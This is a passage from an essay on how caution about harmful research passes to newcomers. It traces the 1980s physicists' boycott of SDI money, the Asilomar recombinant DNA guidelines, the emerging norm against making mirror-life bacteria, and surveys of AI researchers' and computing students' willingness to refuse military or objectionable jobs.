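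That is a good answer to the charge that the boycotters had brought politics into a neutral system, but it doesn't address Ruina's worry about the pressure on colleagues, which some evidence supports. In the poll of physicists, opponents of SDI outnumbered supporters by less than two to one (54% thought it a step in the wrong direction, and 29% disagreed). In public, the difference was far greater. By May 1986, the pledge had 6,500 signatures, while a new group of scientists in favour of SDI had about 90, a ratio of about 72 to one.

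Supporters may have kept quiet to avoid their colleagues' disapproval. They also had less reason to organise, because the government was already on their side. Their group was also new. Whatever the cause, a new student would have seen the 72 to one ratio rather than the two to one ratio, and could easily have concluded that hardly any physicists supported the programme.

### Did the boycott hurt the programme?

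SDI officials were dismissive at first. *`Star wars' stirs debate at colleges* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1985) quotes one who said his office didn't get excited about "two or three universities" and preferred to look at the response to its latest call for proposals. But inquiring about the call took as little effort as signing the boycott pledge, and the 3,000 scientists who inquired may have wanted the money without believing in the shield. In October 1987, a spokesman still said the boycott had had "absolutely no impact".

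If the pledge was meant to deprive SDI of researchers, it probably had little effect. Adjusted for inflation, the programme's funding for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, by which time most signatories had signed. It fell to $101 million in 1987, but Congress was also giving the programme less than it asked for. Sweet reported that military money supplied a growing share of physics research throughout the campaign. Simon Worden, an SDI official, said that very little of the programme's work was basic research anyway, and that few engineers had signed.

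In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. He accepted that his own refusal wouldn't stop the programme, but argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew it couldn't work refused. The boycott never came close to including all of them.

The pledge may have had more effect in Congress. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, said in 1986 that the signatures were "having a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signers on his side. By early 1988, Congress had tried to cut about $2 billion from the $5.7 billion Reagan wanted for that year. A congressional aide told Science for the People that he couldn't say how much of this was due to the boycott. Congress also had the views of the laboratory scientists and an American Physical Society study, which concluded that it would take at least ten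 years of research to find out whether lasers and similar weapons could provide an effective defence. The pledge helped make scientific opposition visible, but the evidence doesn't show that it cut the budget on its own.

### What became of the signers

No study seems to have followed the signers to see whether they kept their promise or how doing so affected them. The magazine Science for the People profiled people who had refused military work. Harrison Barrett, a physicist in Arizona, gave up Air Force support and 20 years of work on optical computing to concentrate on medical imaging. Sarah Tasker, an undergraduate at MIT, had left a laser project before the pledge began, because people in her laboratory were talking about making lasers powerful enough to attract military interest. Andy Ruina spoke of possible "severe career consequences" from refusing defence money. The magazine chose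 these people because they had made an unusual choice, so we can learn little from them about a typical signer. The 2,800 graduate students would be the most useful to trace, since some must later have been offered SDI money.

The activism faded quickly. Wright said most scientists "fall back into equilibrium" and return to their research, and Weissman spoke of people burning out. By 1988 Kistiakowsky saw little point in collecting more names, since the people who hadn't signed the first time would only feel harassed.

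The idea behind the boycott partly survived in other protests. The boycott inspired a pledge against biological and chemical weapons research, which gathered several hundred signatures in its first two months in 1987. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that members of the American Mathematical Society voted to lend SDI no support, with 57% in favour. Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist who thought petitions too easy to sign, stopped teaching physics to physics and engineering majors because he did not want to train weapons makers.

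At MIT, the student committee that had handed out the pledge began campaigning for the university to guarantee that no student would lose funding for refusing to work on military research, such as a supervisor's SDI project.

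## How did caution about genetic engineering reach later biologists?

Molecular biologists also began with a voluntary promise, a decade before the physicists' boycott of missile defence money. But the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of their research, soon made that promise a condition of funding. Later biologists had to work within limits that a small group had worked out before they entered the field, whether or not they agreed with the reasoning.

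### A graduate student's experiment

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His new graduate student, Janet Mertz, wanted to know whether the viral DNA would copy itself inside the bacterium *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what a tumour virus might do there. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of the controversy that followed.

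Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, was another early worrier. He was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and by then head of Cold Spring Harbor, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent the samples a month later, though the NIH eventually adopted precautions of the kind he wanted.

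By 1973 a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA. After hearing about it at a conference that June, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Berg led the resulting committee, which in July 1974 asked scientists throughout the world to join a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have
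- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to the DNA of other viruses or to plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another

This was a sacrifice for some people. Roy Curtiss, a geneticist at the University of Alabama, had already begun experiments of the first kind and pledged to stop them.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume. They discussed matching containment to risk, so that riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, also pressed for "biological containment", using microbes too weak to survive if they escape.

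Watson had helped to write the call for a moratorium, but he now wanted to end it without the proposed restrictions. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence, liability and the government departments that might step in if they failed to agree. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement, which passed at noon the next day. Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against it.

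The motives behind that vote are hard to separate. A biologist could have supported the statement out of fear of an epidemic or of Congress, and only the first motive clearly counts as restraint.

### Caution as laboratory routine

The day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines followed in July 1976. Universities had to set up local review committees, now called institutional biosafety committees, and the scientist in charge of a project had to train the staff in safe procedures.

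In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, writes that researchers complied because they knew they could lose their grants if they broke the guidelines. Most of the money for recombinant DNA research came from the federal government. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. The NIH imposed penalties that affected his current grants and his chances of winning new ones for three years.

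Funding rules differ from persuasion because they don't depend on what the newcomer believes. An argument for caution has to convince people that the harm is greater than they thought, or that holding back would make more difference. A funding rule can leave both estimates unchanged and still make holding back more attractive, because carrying on now puts the grant at risk. A student who joined a laboratory in 1980 might have thought recombinant bacteria perfectly safe, or never have thought about them, and still used the required equipment.

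To such a student, the norm may hardly have seemed moral. Before the controversy, Fredrickson recalls, scientists handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with a cotton plug for protection. The NIH guidelines now prohibit mouth pipetting even at the lowest level of containment. A student today learns to use a mechanical pipette in the first week and would probably find the old method disgusting rather than unethical. Asilomar was not the only cause, since better equipment and other safety rules would have ended the practice anyway. But the example shows how a precaution can become a habit that nobody needs to defend.

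The scientists who attended Asilomar went home and explained the restrictions to anxious colleagues and laboratory staff, who could ask them questions. People who joined later were more likely to learn the rules from a manual or a training session, which is efficient but can leave out the reasons for them.

### Did biologists learn, or did they stop worrying?

The rules stayed strict until the end of 1978. The NIH then relaxed them, with some delays, and moved faster in the early 1980s. By about 1982, it had handed the little remaining oversight to local institutions. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the advisory committee set recombinant DNA research back by "2 or 3 years at the most".

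That is an informed impression rather than a measurement, and it comes from someone who admired the committee. About four years and five months passed between the call for a moratorium and the first real relaxation. Scientists could do a lot of work under containment for most of that time, so an overall delay of two or three years seems plausible. But the delay must have varied widely between projects. Under the strictest rules, some experiments had to be done in high-containment laboratories, which were scarce, and a doctoral student whose thesis depended on such an experiment could have lost years.

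On one reading, biologists relaxed because they had learned the danger was small. At a conference in Falmouth in 1977, scientists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Maxine Singer, who had co-written the first public letter about the hazards, was complaining by early 1979 that the rules were loosening too slowly. Other industrialised countries relaxed their policies at about the same time, as one would expect if they were all responding to the same evidence.

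On the other reading, caution faded as its drawbacks became clearer. In 1980 and 1981, some of the organisers of Asilomar supported proposals to abolish the advisory committee they had called for and to make the remaining rules voluntary. Companies such as Genentech were already preparing for large-scale production, and the universities had patented one of the main techniques. Governments might have relaxed their rules at around the same time because none wanted its scientists to fall behind. The absence of accidents also doesn't show that the research was safe, since containment could have prevented them.

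Learning seems the better explanation for why the original fear faded, because much of the evidence about *E. coli* arrived before the main relaxation of the rules. That evidence doesn't justify a general belief that genetic engineering is safe, since the Falmouth scientists were considering accidents with one weakened strain.

The same committee was also cautious about a newer hazard, experiments that put genes into patients. In 1984 and 1985 one of its working groups wrote a framework for judging these experiments, and the committee agreed to review each proposal. The first authorised experiment did not take place until 1990. This is evidence that the institution remained cautious, but we can't tell from it how ordinary biologists felt, and nobody seems to have surveyed them regularly through those years.

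### The people who weren't invited

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's main legacy is its approach to self-regulation, in which scientists take charge of the risks of their own work. In his view, this may have won them autonomy and public acquiescence in the short run but eventually produced "reactive distrust". His criticism is partly about who had a say.

The details of the meeting support him. Berg chose the participants, and nearly all were experts in the field. Sixteen journalists could attend, on condition that they filed no stories until it was over. Science for the People, the group whose magazine later covered the physicists' boycott, circulated an open letter demanding public participation. Molecular biologists helped write it, but the conference never formally discussed it.

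Walters takes a kinder view, arguing that scientists who raised safety questions before anyone was harmed made the public more confident that they would be honest in future. The NIH committee met in public, and in late 1978 it gained members from outside science. Both men may be right about different years. By the time outsiders joined, scientists had already defined the problem as keeping microbes inside laboratories. The town meetings, lawsuits and bills in Congress in the intervening period suggest that public trust was not yet settled.

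The way senior biologists tell this story could affect newcomers as much as the rules do. A student who hears about Asilomar as a triumph of responsibility may learn that scientists should think about harm before they act, and also that they should settle the matter among themselves.

### Accidents, but not misuse

Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the safety training that followed dealt mainly with accidents. In the 2000s, the sociologist Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, a specialist in biological weapons, investigated what practising life scientists knew about deliberate misuse. They held dozens of seminars, first at British universities and later in more than a dozen other countries. They presented real cases, such as an Australian experiment that unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus able to kill vaccinated mice, then asked participants whether scientists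 should do such work and whether they should publish it.

Rappert and Dando found little sign that participants saw biological weapons as a substantial threat or thought that research like their own might contribute to one. Few knew about the policy debate, and many were unfamiliar with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. These were group discussions rather than a random survey, and quiet participants may have known more than talkative ones. Some scientists may also have judged correctly that their own work posed little danger, but that judgement is unlikely to explain why many were unfamiliar with the treaty.

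After a generation of routine containment, biologists had evidently learned to contain microbes, but many had not learned to ask who else might use their results. Even those who learned about this problem might not have changed what they did, like the engineers who took ethics courses, so Rappert and Dando's seminars are better evidence about awareness than about restraint.

The iGEM competition reaches people much earlier in their careers. Each year, teams of students from many countries engineer living things, usually microbes, and present the results. Teams may freely use listed low-risk organisms and genetic parts, but need permission to use others. They must describe their safety precautions and may not release modified organisms outside the laboratory. iGEM added a special rule for gene drives after one team took them up in 2016. A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through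 a wild population, so containment procedures written for laboratory bacteria would not have covered the main concern.

A team that breaks the rules can lose its place in the competition, so a first-year student learns the norm along with the penalty for breaking it. A study could test whether the caution outlasts the penalty by following former competitors into laboratories with laxer supervision and comparing them with colleagues who never competed.

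### A bacterium that nobody can build yet

Biologists are now trying to establish a new norm of restraint, this time for mirror life, before the technology exists. Many of life's molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. The amino acids in natural proteins are almost all left-handed, while the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Mirror life would consist of organisms in which all these molecules are reversed, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

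Chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, which may lead to longer-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes don't easily break them down. A mirror bacterium could be dangerous for much the same reason. Immune defences, most antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria all rely on fitting molecules of a particular shape. A mirror bacterium might escape all of them, feed on nutrients that have no handedness, and spread through people, crops and wildlife.

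Scientists had published a warning about mirror life in 1992, but funders still supported the idea. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes describes a February 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists suggested exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation. Mirror bacteria were a leading candidate. That year, the foundation awarded several million dollars to researchers who hoped to make mirror cells and use them safely. Ornes reports that Open Philanthropy also began funding Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, including work on the risks of mirror life.

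In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the scientists had worked towards making mirror life. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names two of them, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, and says that some of the 38 had received the 2019 grant.

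This is unusually good evidence that scientists changed their minds, because selection can't easily explain why people who had wanted to build something, and had the money to do it, decided that nobody should. But we can't infer from it how many others heard the same argument and didn't change their minds, because the group that wrote the warning wasn't a representative sample of the field.

Most biologists give up little by supporting this halt, since nobody can make a mirror cell yet and the usual estimate is another 10 to 30 years. In 1974, Curtiss and others stopped experiments they could have carried out that week. The long delay also gives scientists time to test many of the fears about mirror life with harmless components, whereas the experiments restricted in the 1970s were often the ones needed to measure the danger. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the biosecurity researcher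 Paul-Enguerrand Fady suggests checking whether the immune system really would miss mirror bacteria. His simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against them, but the evidence on immunity is less certain.

### From a warning to a rule

Several meetings in 2025 aimed to make the warning more definite. A conference marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary produced a plea that nobody create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Scientists also met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

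Some funders have already acted. Ireland writes that several in the United States have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, or have told synthetic biologists to avoid enabling it. Britain's main public research funder has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. *Mirror Life Threats*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, proposes enlisting funders, institutional biosafety committees and publishers. The NIH used largely the same channel in 1976.

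It may work less well now. Walters gives figures for American spending on health research, which show how far industry had already overtaken government by the 1990s:

| | Federal government | Industry | Federal share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $6.8 billion | $6.2 billion | 52% |
| 1995 | $13.4 billion | $18.6 billion | 42% |

A company that funds its own research has no grant to lose. The threat also crosses borders, and China's national science foundation has supported work on mirror-image versions of the machinery that copies and reads genes.

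Hurlbut's complaint about Asilomar also applies to the new campaign. Scientists who wrote the 2024 warning now hold meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The fund asked the US National Academies to run a workshop, supported a meeting of more than 125 people that *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes, and provides staff for an international working group on policy. Someone has to organise this work, and these scientists have asked for contrary evidence. But a young biologist who sees several respected bodies reach similar conclusions should not count them as fully independent.

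### The objectors

Some biologists think the danger of mirror bacteria is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, expects them to compete poorly with natural bacteria, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. He also doubts the value of raising an alarm so early. David Van Valen, a bioengineer at the California Institute of Technology, called most of the concerns "overblown" (quoted in Bellard, 2025).

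Even if Ellington is right about most mirror bacteria, the project may not be safe. Scientists might engineer one to digest ordinary nutrients, and even one that competes poorly could cause a serious infection in a patient whose immune system didn't recognise it. His point about timing is stronger, since a warning issued decades early may discourage useful work long before it prevents any harm. Those who issued the warning reply that ordinary, well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody objected.

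Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, did not sign the 2024 warning. SNS's *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026) calls him the only leading researcher in the area who didn't, and quotes him comparing unconventional ideas to the "odd fish" that manages to jump out of the water. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports that in 2016 his team made a strand of mirror DNA that a mirror enzyme could copy. His work would suffer more than most if funders restricted too broad a range of research. But a scientist with no wish to build a mirror bacterium could still reject the statement because it also called for scrutiny of research that might lead to one.

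### How small steps can pass a limit

*Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) is about where to draw that line. Its five authors, two of whom were in the group that prepared the 2024 warning, agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria. But they object that a ban on the final product doesn't specify which earlier steps are allowed. Some scientists could read it as permitting all research up to the point where making a mirror cell is almost trivial. Others could read it as forbidding any research that might someday help make one, which would threaten much of biochemistry.

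The first danger can arise without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mirror cell would cost $1 billion to make today, and that five useful projects each cut the remaining cost by 80%. It would then cost $320,000. Each project may have had good medical reasons, and no committee approved a mirror cell, but many more people could now afford to make one.

Evans and colleagues want barriers along this slope, where scientists must stop and reassess. A good barrier marks a difference that people care about, and it is obvious when someone crosses it. "Serious disease" fails as a limit on gene editing because people disagree about which conditions are serious, and researchers can move gradually from one to the next. The line between changing a patient's own cells and making changes that children will inherit is much clearer. They say it has held for 50 years, though the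 Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped to create gene-edited babies. Other scientists condemned him and a court sent him to prison, so the norm survived the violation.

They suggest five possible barriers for mirror life. Two of them concern the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins:

| Stop before anyone... | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| builds an ordinary ribosome from scratch | It would block useful research on normal biology |
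| builds a mirror ribosome | It would give up a possible way to make mirror drugs |
| encloses mirror machinery in a membrane or cell wall | It is close to a working cell, and people may already have invested in going further |
| makes a mirror cell that can reproduce | Few people would build a sterile cell unless they hoped to take the next step |
| makes a mirror cell that can survive outside special conditions | The 2024 authors oppose mirror organisms even with built-in containment |

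The second option, prohibiting the making of a mirror ribosome, looks the most promising. Evans and colleagues say this could be the prohibited step for now, because a mirror cell couldn't function without a mirror ribosome and other mirror research could continue. Fady also opposes making one, though he could accept its use for manufacturing outside cells if nobody ever put it into a living or synthetic cell.

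The weak point of the proposal is the phrase "for now". Evans and colleagues want society to be able to move a barrier after weighing the risks and benefits. A critic could reply that a field which moves its limit whenever the next step looks worthwhile is still on a slippery slope, even if it deliberates before each move. Fixed limits also cause problems, as biologists found in the late 1970s, when the first guidelines lacked a clear procedure for revision. Before anyone has a product that depends on moving the barrier, it would help to decide what evidence would justify moving it.

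### What newcomers are learning in 2026

*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) still describes mirror life as hypothetical and possibly 10 to 30 years away. No research group is known to be trying to make it, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) notes that, as of July, governments had not set out policies on it and few non-specialists had heard of it. The international working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace plans to publish recommendations on where guardrails should go.

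The norm has begun to enter official training. In January 2026, two biosecurity experts gave a webinar on mirror life to the Public Health Agency of Canada. On its training site, in *Mirror Life Webinar*, the agency states that mirror organisms "are not expected to have any benefits". WHO is more cautious and sees few foreseeable benefits. It mentions that mirror bacteria might be used to produce drugs, and explains why chemists could probably make those drugs in other ways. The agency's shorter version is easier to teach, but a student who learned only that version would be poorly prepared to answer a colleague who proposed a plausible medical use.

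Funders may also influence who enters the field. A student who wants to build a mirror bacterium will now struggle to find a grant and may choose another subject without accepting that the idea is dangerous. If a survey in 2046 finds that almost all synthetic biologists oppose mirror life, that will be partly because the warning persuaded some of them and partly because some people who disagreed with it never entered the field.

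## Does worry about AI change which jobs and projects newcomers accept?

Advanced AI, unlike mirror life, offers newcomers plenty of funding, mostly in companies, so holding back tends to mean turning down an attractive job. Many researchers say they would refuse some kinds of work, but students looking for jobs rank ethics below pay, location and almost everything else. No study seems to have followed people who fear an AI catastrophe through a job search, so the best evidence concerns other harms, such as weapons and the loss of privacy.

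### What researchers said they would refuse

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from September and October 2019. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it. The survey asked whether they supported other researchers in their country working on military uses of AI:

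| Military use | Strongly oppose | Average, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Logistics | 6% | 0.5 |

People who opposed a use of AI said what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid the project, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and less than 1% said they would do nothing. Across the whole sample, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in public.

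These answers may not predict what people would do. The survey counted threats to resign together with resignations, though a threat is much less risky. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, where many would never face the choice. And they had recently seen a protest succeed. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon computer vision project, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the survey, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it. A new graduate with rent to pay and no publications might be much less willing to resign.

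The objections were mostly to armed forces. On a trust scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. Scientific associations scored above 2. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than most other technology companies, and Facebook scored lowest among the American ones. A newcomer who absorbed these attitudes could refuse a defence contract but see no problem with a job at OpenAI.

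Newer data suggest less resistance to military work, but they come from a different group of people. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports a survey of commercial AI firms. Nearly 65% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with the US Department of Defense using AI for lethal purposes, and 11% were not. The difficulty and cost of defence contracts seemed to deter firms more than ethical concerns did. Opinion may have shifted since 2019, but "lethal purposes" includes weapons that a person controls, and someone answering for a company has to consider its revenue.

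### Holding back results

Researchers can also show restraint in what they publish. In the 2019 survey, 59% of respondents agreed that institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of a paper's ethical implications. While 84% thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

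OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text generator, matched these preferences fairly well. In 2019 the company published a paper and a smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, citing the danger of malicious use, and released it eight months later. OpenAI had shared what most researchers thought it had to share, though critics could object to the delay.

The following year, NeurIPS required authors to submit a statement of their work's possible impacts, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers. Like the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, this requirement applied to doctoral students whatever they believed. But it was much less demanding, because a student could write a paragraph about possible harms without changing the research. Four rejections among thousands of submissions are also a weak deterrent.

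Leading AI companies routinely keep the inner workings of their best models private. This could prevent misuse, but it also keeps the models from competitors, so it's hard to know how much of it is restraint. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) treats problems with openness as one result of industry's dominance of AI research. A new employee who learns not to publish may be learning commercial secrecy rather than caution.

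### What students do when they apply for jobs

The closest look at real choices comes from Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, who surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Participants first listed the companies they had applied to and ranked what mattered to them in a job:

| Consideration | Average rank (1 is most important) |
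|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

A low rank doesn't prove indifference, because someone could rule out a few companies on principle and then choose among the rest by pay. But about two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and many of those applicants objected to things these companies do.

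Respondents next reported how concerned they were about their labour contributing to five harms: military use, exploitative working conditions, environmental damage, invasion of privacy and damage to mental health. The survey used these answers to find the conflicts. If someone worried about military use but had applied to Amazon, for example, the software showed them a description of Amazon's military work, and they said whether this changed their mind. Of the people with such a conflict, 55% said they were now less likely to apply.

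That figure probably overestimates how many people would hold back. The participants had just seen their own inconsistency on a screen, and nobody checked what they did afterwards. On the other hand, some people who apply for a job might still turn it down. One participant said that cloud services for the military wouldn't stop them from applying but would affect their decision to accept an offer.

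Around a fifth of those who wouldn't change their plans said that pay and prestige mattered more. About as many said that large companies inevitably do such things, or gave another moral argument. Others blamed managers or legislators, or argued that the company would hire somebody else. Canadians tended to describe desperation, and one would take "an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Americans spoke more about rewards, and one said that whether they applied depended on "how much they are willing to buy my morals from me".

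The university also seemed to matter. At Waterloo and Toronto, where the largest companies recruit heavily, 83% had applied to at least one of them, compared with 40% at Queen's University. Recruiters may have made these jobs seem normal, or ambitious students may have chosen Waterloo and Toronto because the recruiters go there.

Abdalla and colleagues also conclude that students underestimate how much their peers care. For example, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades privacy, but only 1% thought that strong concern was the field's view. This looks like the mistake that the landlords made in 1972. However, students had to choose one description for the whole field, and "strongly concerned" is a poor description of a field in which 22% are strongly concerned. Students could therefore have given these answers even if they all judged their peers correctly. Asking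 them to guess what percentage of their peers were strongly concerned would have been a better test.

The sample was small and mostly Canadian, and none of the five harms was an AI catastrophe. A student who fears extinction might be more willing to give up a salary than one who dislikes targeted advertising. But extinction is also a more remote harm, and the student would be at least as tempted to leave it to legislators.

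Pay may matter less to graduates in general. *Beyond the Paycheck* (2026), from NACE, an American association of colleges and employers, reports that this year's graduates across all subjects most wanted career growth, followed by benefits, job security, friendly coworkers and a high starting salary.

### Pledges against particular employers

Since 2016, organisers have asked technology workers and students to publicly refuse certain work, much as physicists did with missile defence. Signers of the "Never Again" pledge, which began after Donald Trump's election, promised not to help build a registry of people based on their religion or help with mass deportations. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, the pledge had about 60 signatures on its first day and nearly 3,000 when it closed. neveragain.tech's *Where to go from here* describes signers ranging from individual professionals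 to executives, so most were probably not newcomers.

Later pledges aimed at recruitment. In September 2019, students began pledging not to work for Palantir, a data analysis company, because of its contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). More than 1,200 students from 17 campuses signed in the first ten days, according to #NoTechForICE's *Students Launch Campaign Targeting Palantir* (2019). The campaign's later page, *Students vs ICE*, gives a total of more than 3,000 from over 35 campuses. Mijente, the group behind the campaign, told Euronews (2019) that it chose campuses because Palantir needs graduates. The group took the idea from students who had tried to stop Dow Chemical, which made napalm, from recruiting during the Vietnam War.

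Another campaign, No Tech for Apartheid, asked students to refuse jobs at Google and Amazon until the companies ended Project Nimbus, a $1.22 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The New Arab's *Hundreds of students boycott graduate jobs at Google, Amazon* reported more than 550 signers in the pledge's early months. Engadget's *More than 1,000 students pledge not to work at Google and Amazon* reported over 1,100 by June 2024, including some young workers.

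As with the physicists' pledge, many signers may have given up little, since students who found Palantir repellent were unlikely to apply anyway. Nobody seems to have checked whether signers of any of these pledges kept their word. Researchers could do so, at least where the names are public, by comparing signers' career profiles with those of classmates who took the same courses and didn't sign.

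The pledges also did less than the missile defence boycott to show newcomers what their field expected. Most of the physics faculty at Illinois and Princeton had signed on to the boycott. A Berkeley spokesman told Campus Reform, a conservative news site, that 200 of the university's 42,000 students, or about 0.5%, had signed the Palantir pledge. The share must have been higher among computing students if they supplied most of the signatures, but a new student could still easily have finished the degree without meeting a signer.

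There is little sign that the employers gave in. In 2024, Google fired some of the employees who had protested against Nimbus (Fortune, 2024). Palantir was still recruiting on campuses in 2026. According to *Palantir And Cornell* (2026), an anonymous activist page, student engineering teams invited the company to hold a private session at Cornell in March. The same year, student and staff groups at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, condemned the decision to invite Palantir to a recruiting fair (CLADS, *Condemnation of Palantir’s participation at the EPFL Forum*). Companies can also recruit outside universities. Fortune (2025) described a Palantir fellowship for 22 people straight out of high school, though there is no evidence that the pledge prompted it.

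All three pledges were objections to particular customers or uses, so a student could keep them all and still take a job training the world's most powerful AI model.

### Where graduates go

Most new AI doctors in the United States and Canada take jobs in companies, although the share has fallen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these numbers for graduates who went into industry, universities or government:

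| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Universities | 79 | 145 |
| Industry's share of the three | 77% | 65% |

The share entering industry fell because almost all the additional graduates went to universities, while the number entering industry barely changed. This could mean that more people wanted academic careers, or that companies had stopped increasing their hiring. It doesn't suggest that many new PhDs were turning away from industry because they worried about AI.

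The shift away from industry may already have ended. The Computing Research Association publishes figures on new PhDs in all computing fields at American universities. Among departments that reported every year, industry's share fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025. Universities had no information about the jobs of more than a quarter of the 2025 graduates.

Both sets of figures sort people only by sector, so they don't show how many graduates go into AI safety. A researcher who tests AI models for dangerous abilities at Anthropic and one who improves advertising at Meta both count as industry. People who give up computing altogether because of AI would be even harder to find. News stories occasionally describe students who have left university because they expect AI to bring catastrophe or make their degrees worthless, but there could be a few such cases even if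 almost nobody leaves the field.

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that new computer science enrolments fell by 13% for bachelor's degrees, 10% for master's degrees and 15% for doctorates. Stanford HAI links the undergraduate decline to a weaker market for entry-level jobs, as AI takes over coding tasks, and visa problems have kept some foreign students away. These are more obvious reasons for the decline than fear of AI's dangers, though that fear could explain some of it.

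The job market is mixed for those who stay in the field. *US's computer engineering grads post second-highest unemployment rate* (Ngo, 2026) puts unemployment at 7.8% among computer engineering graduates, compared with 5.6% among recent graduates as a whole. Yet projected starting pay for computer science graduates rose nearly 7% this year to $81,535 (Fortune, 2026). For new PhDs, *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026*, also by Ngo, gives a projected average of $121,667, down 4.2%. Graduates give up much more by refusing a job when it is their only offer than when they have five.

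Limited computing power at universities gives researchers who want to study the most advanced systems another reason to join a company. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train AI models) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models that year. This affects cautious researchers too, since someone at a university who wants to make frontier models safer may have trouble getting access to one.

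### Join or refuse?

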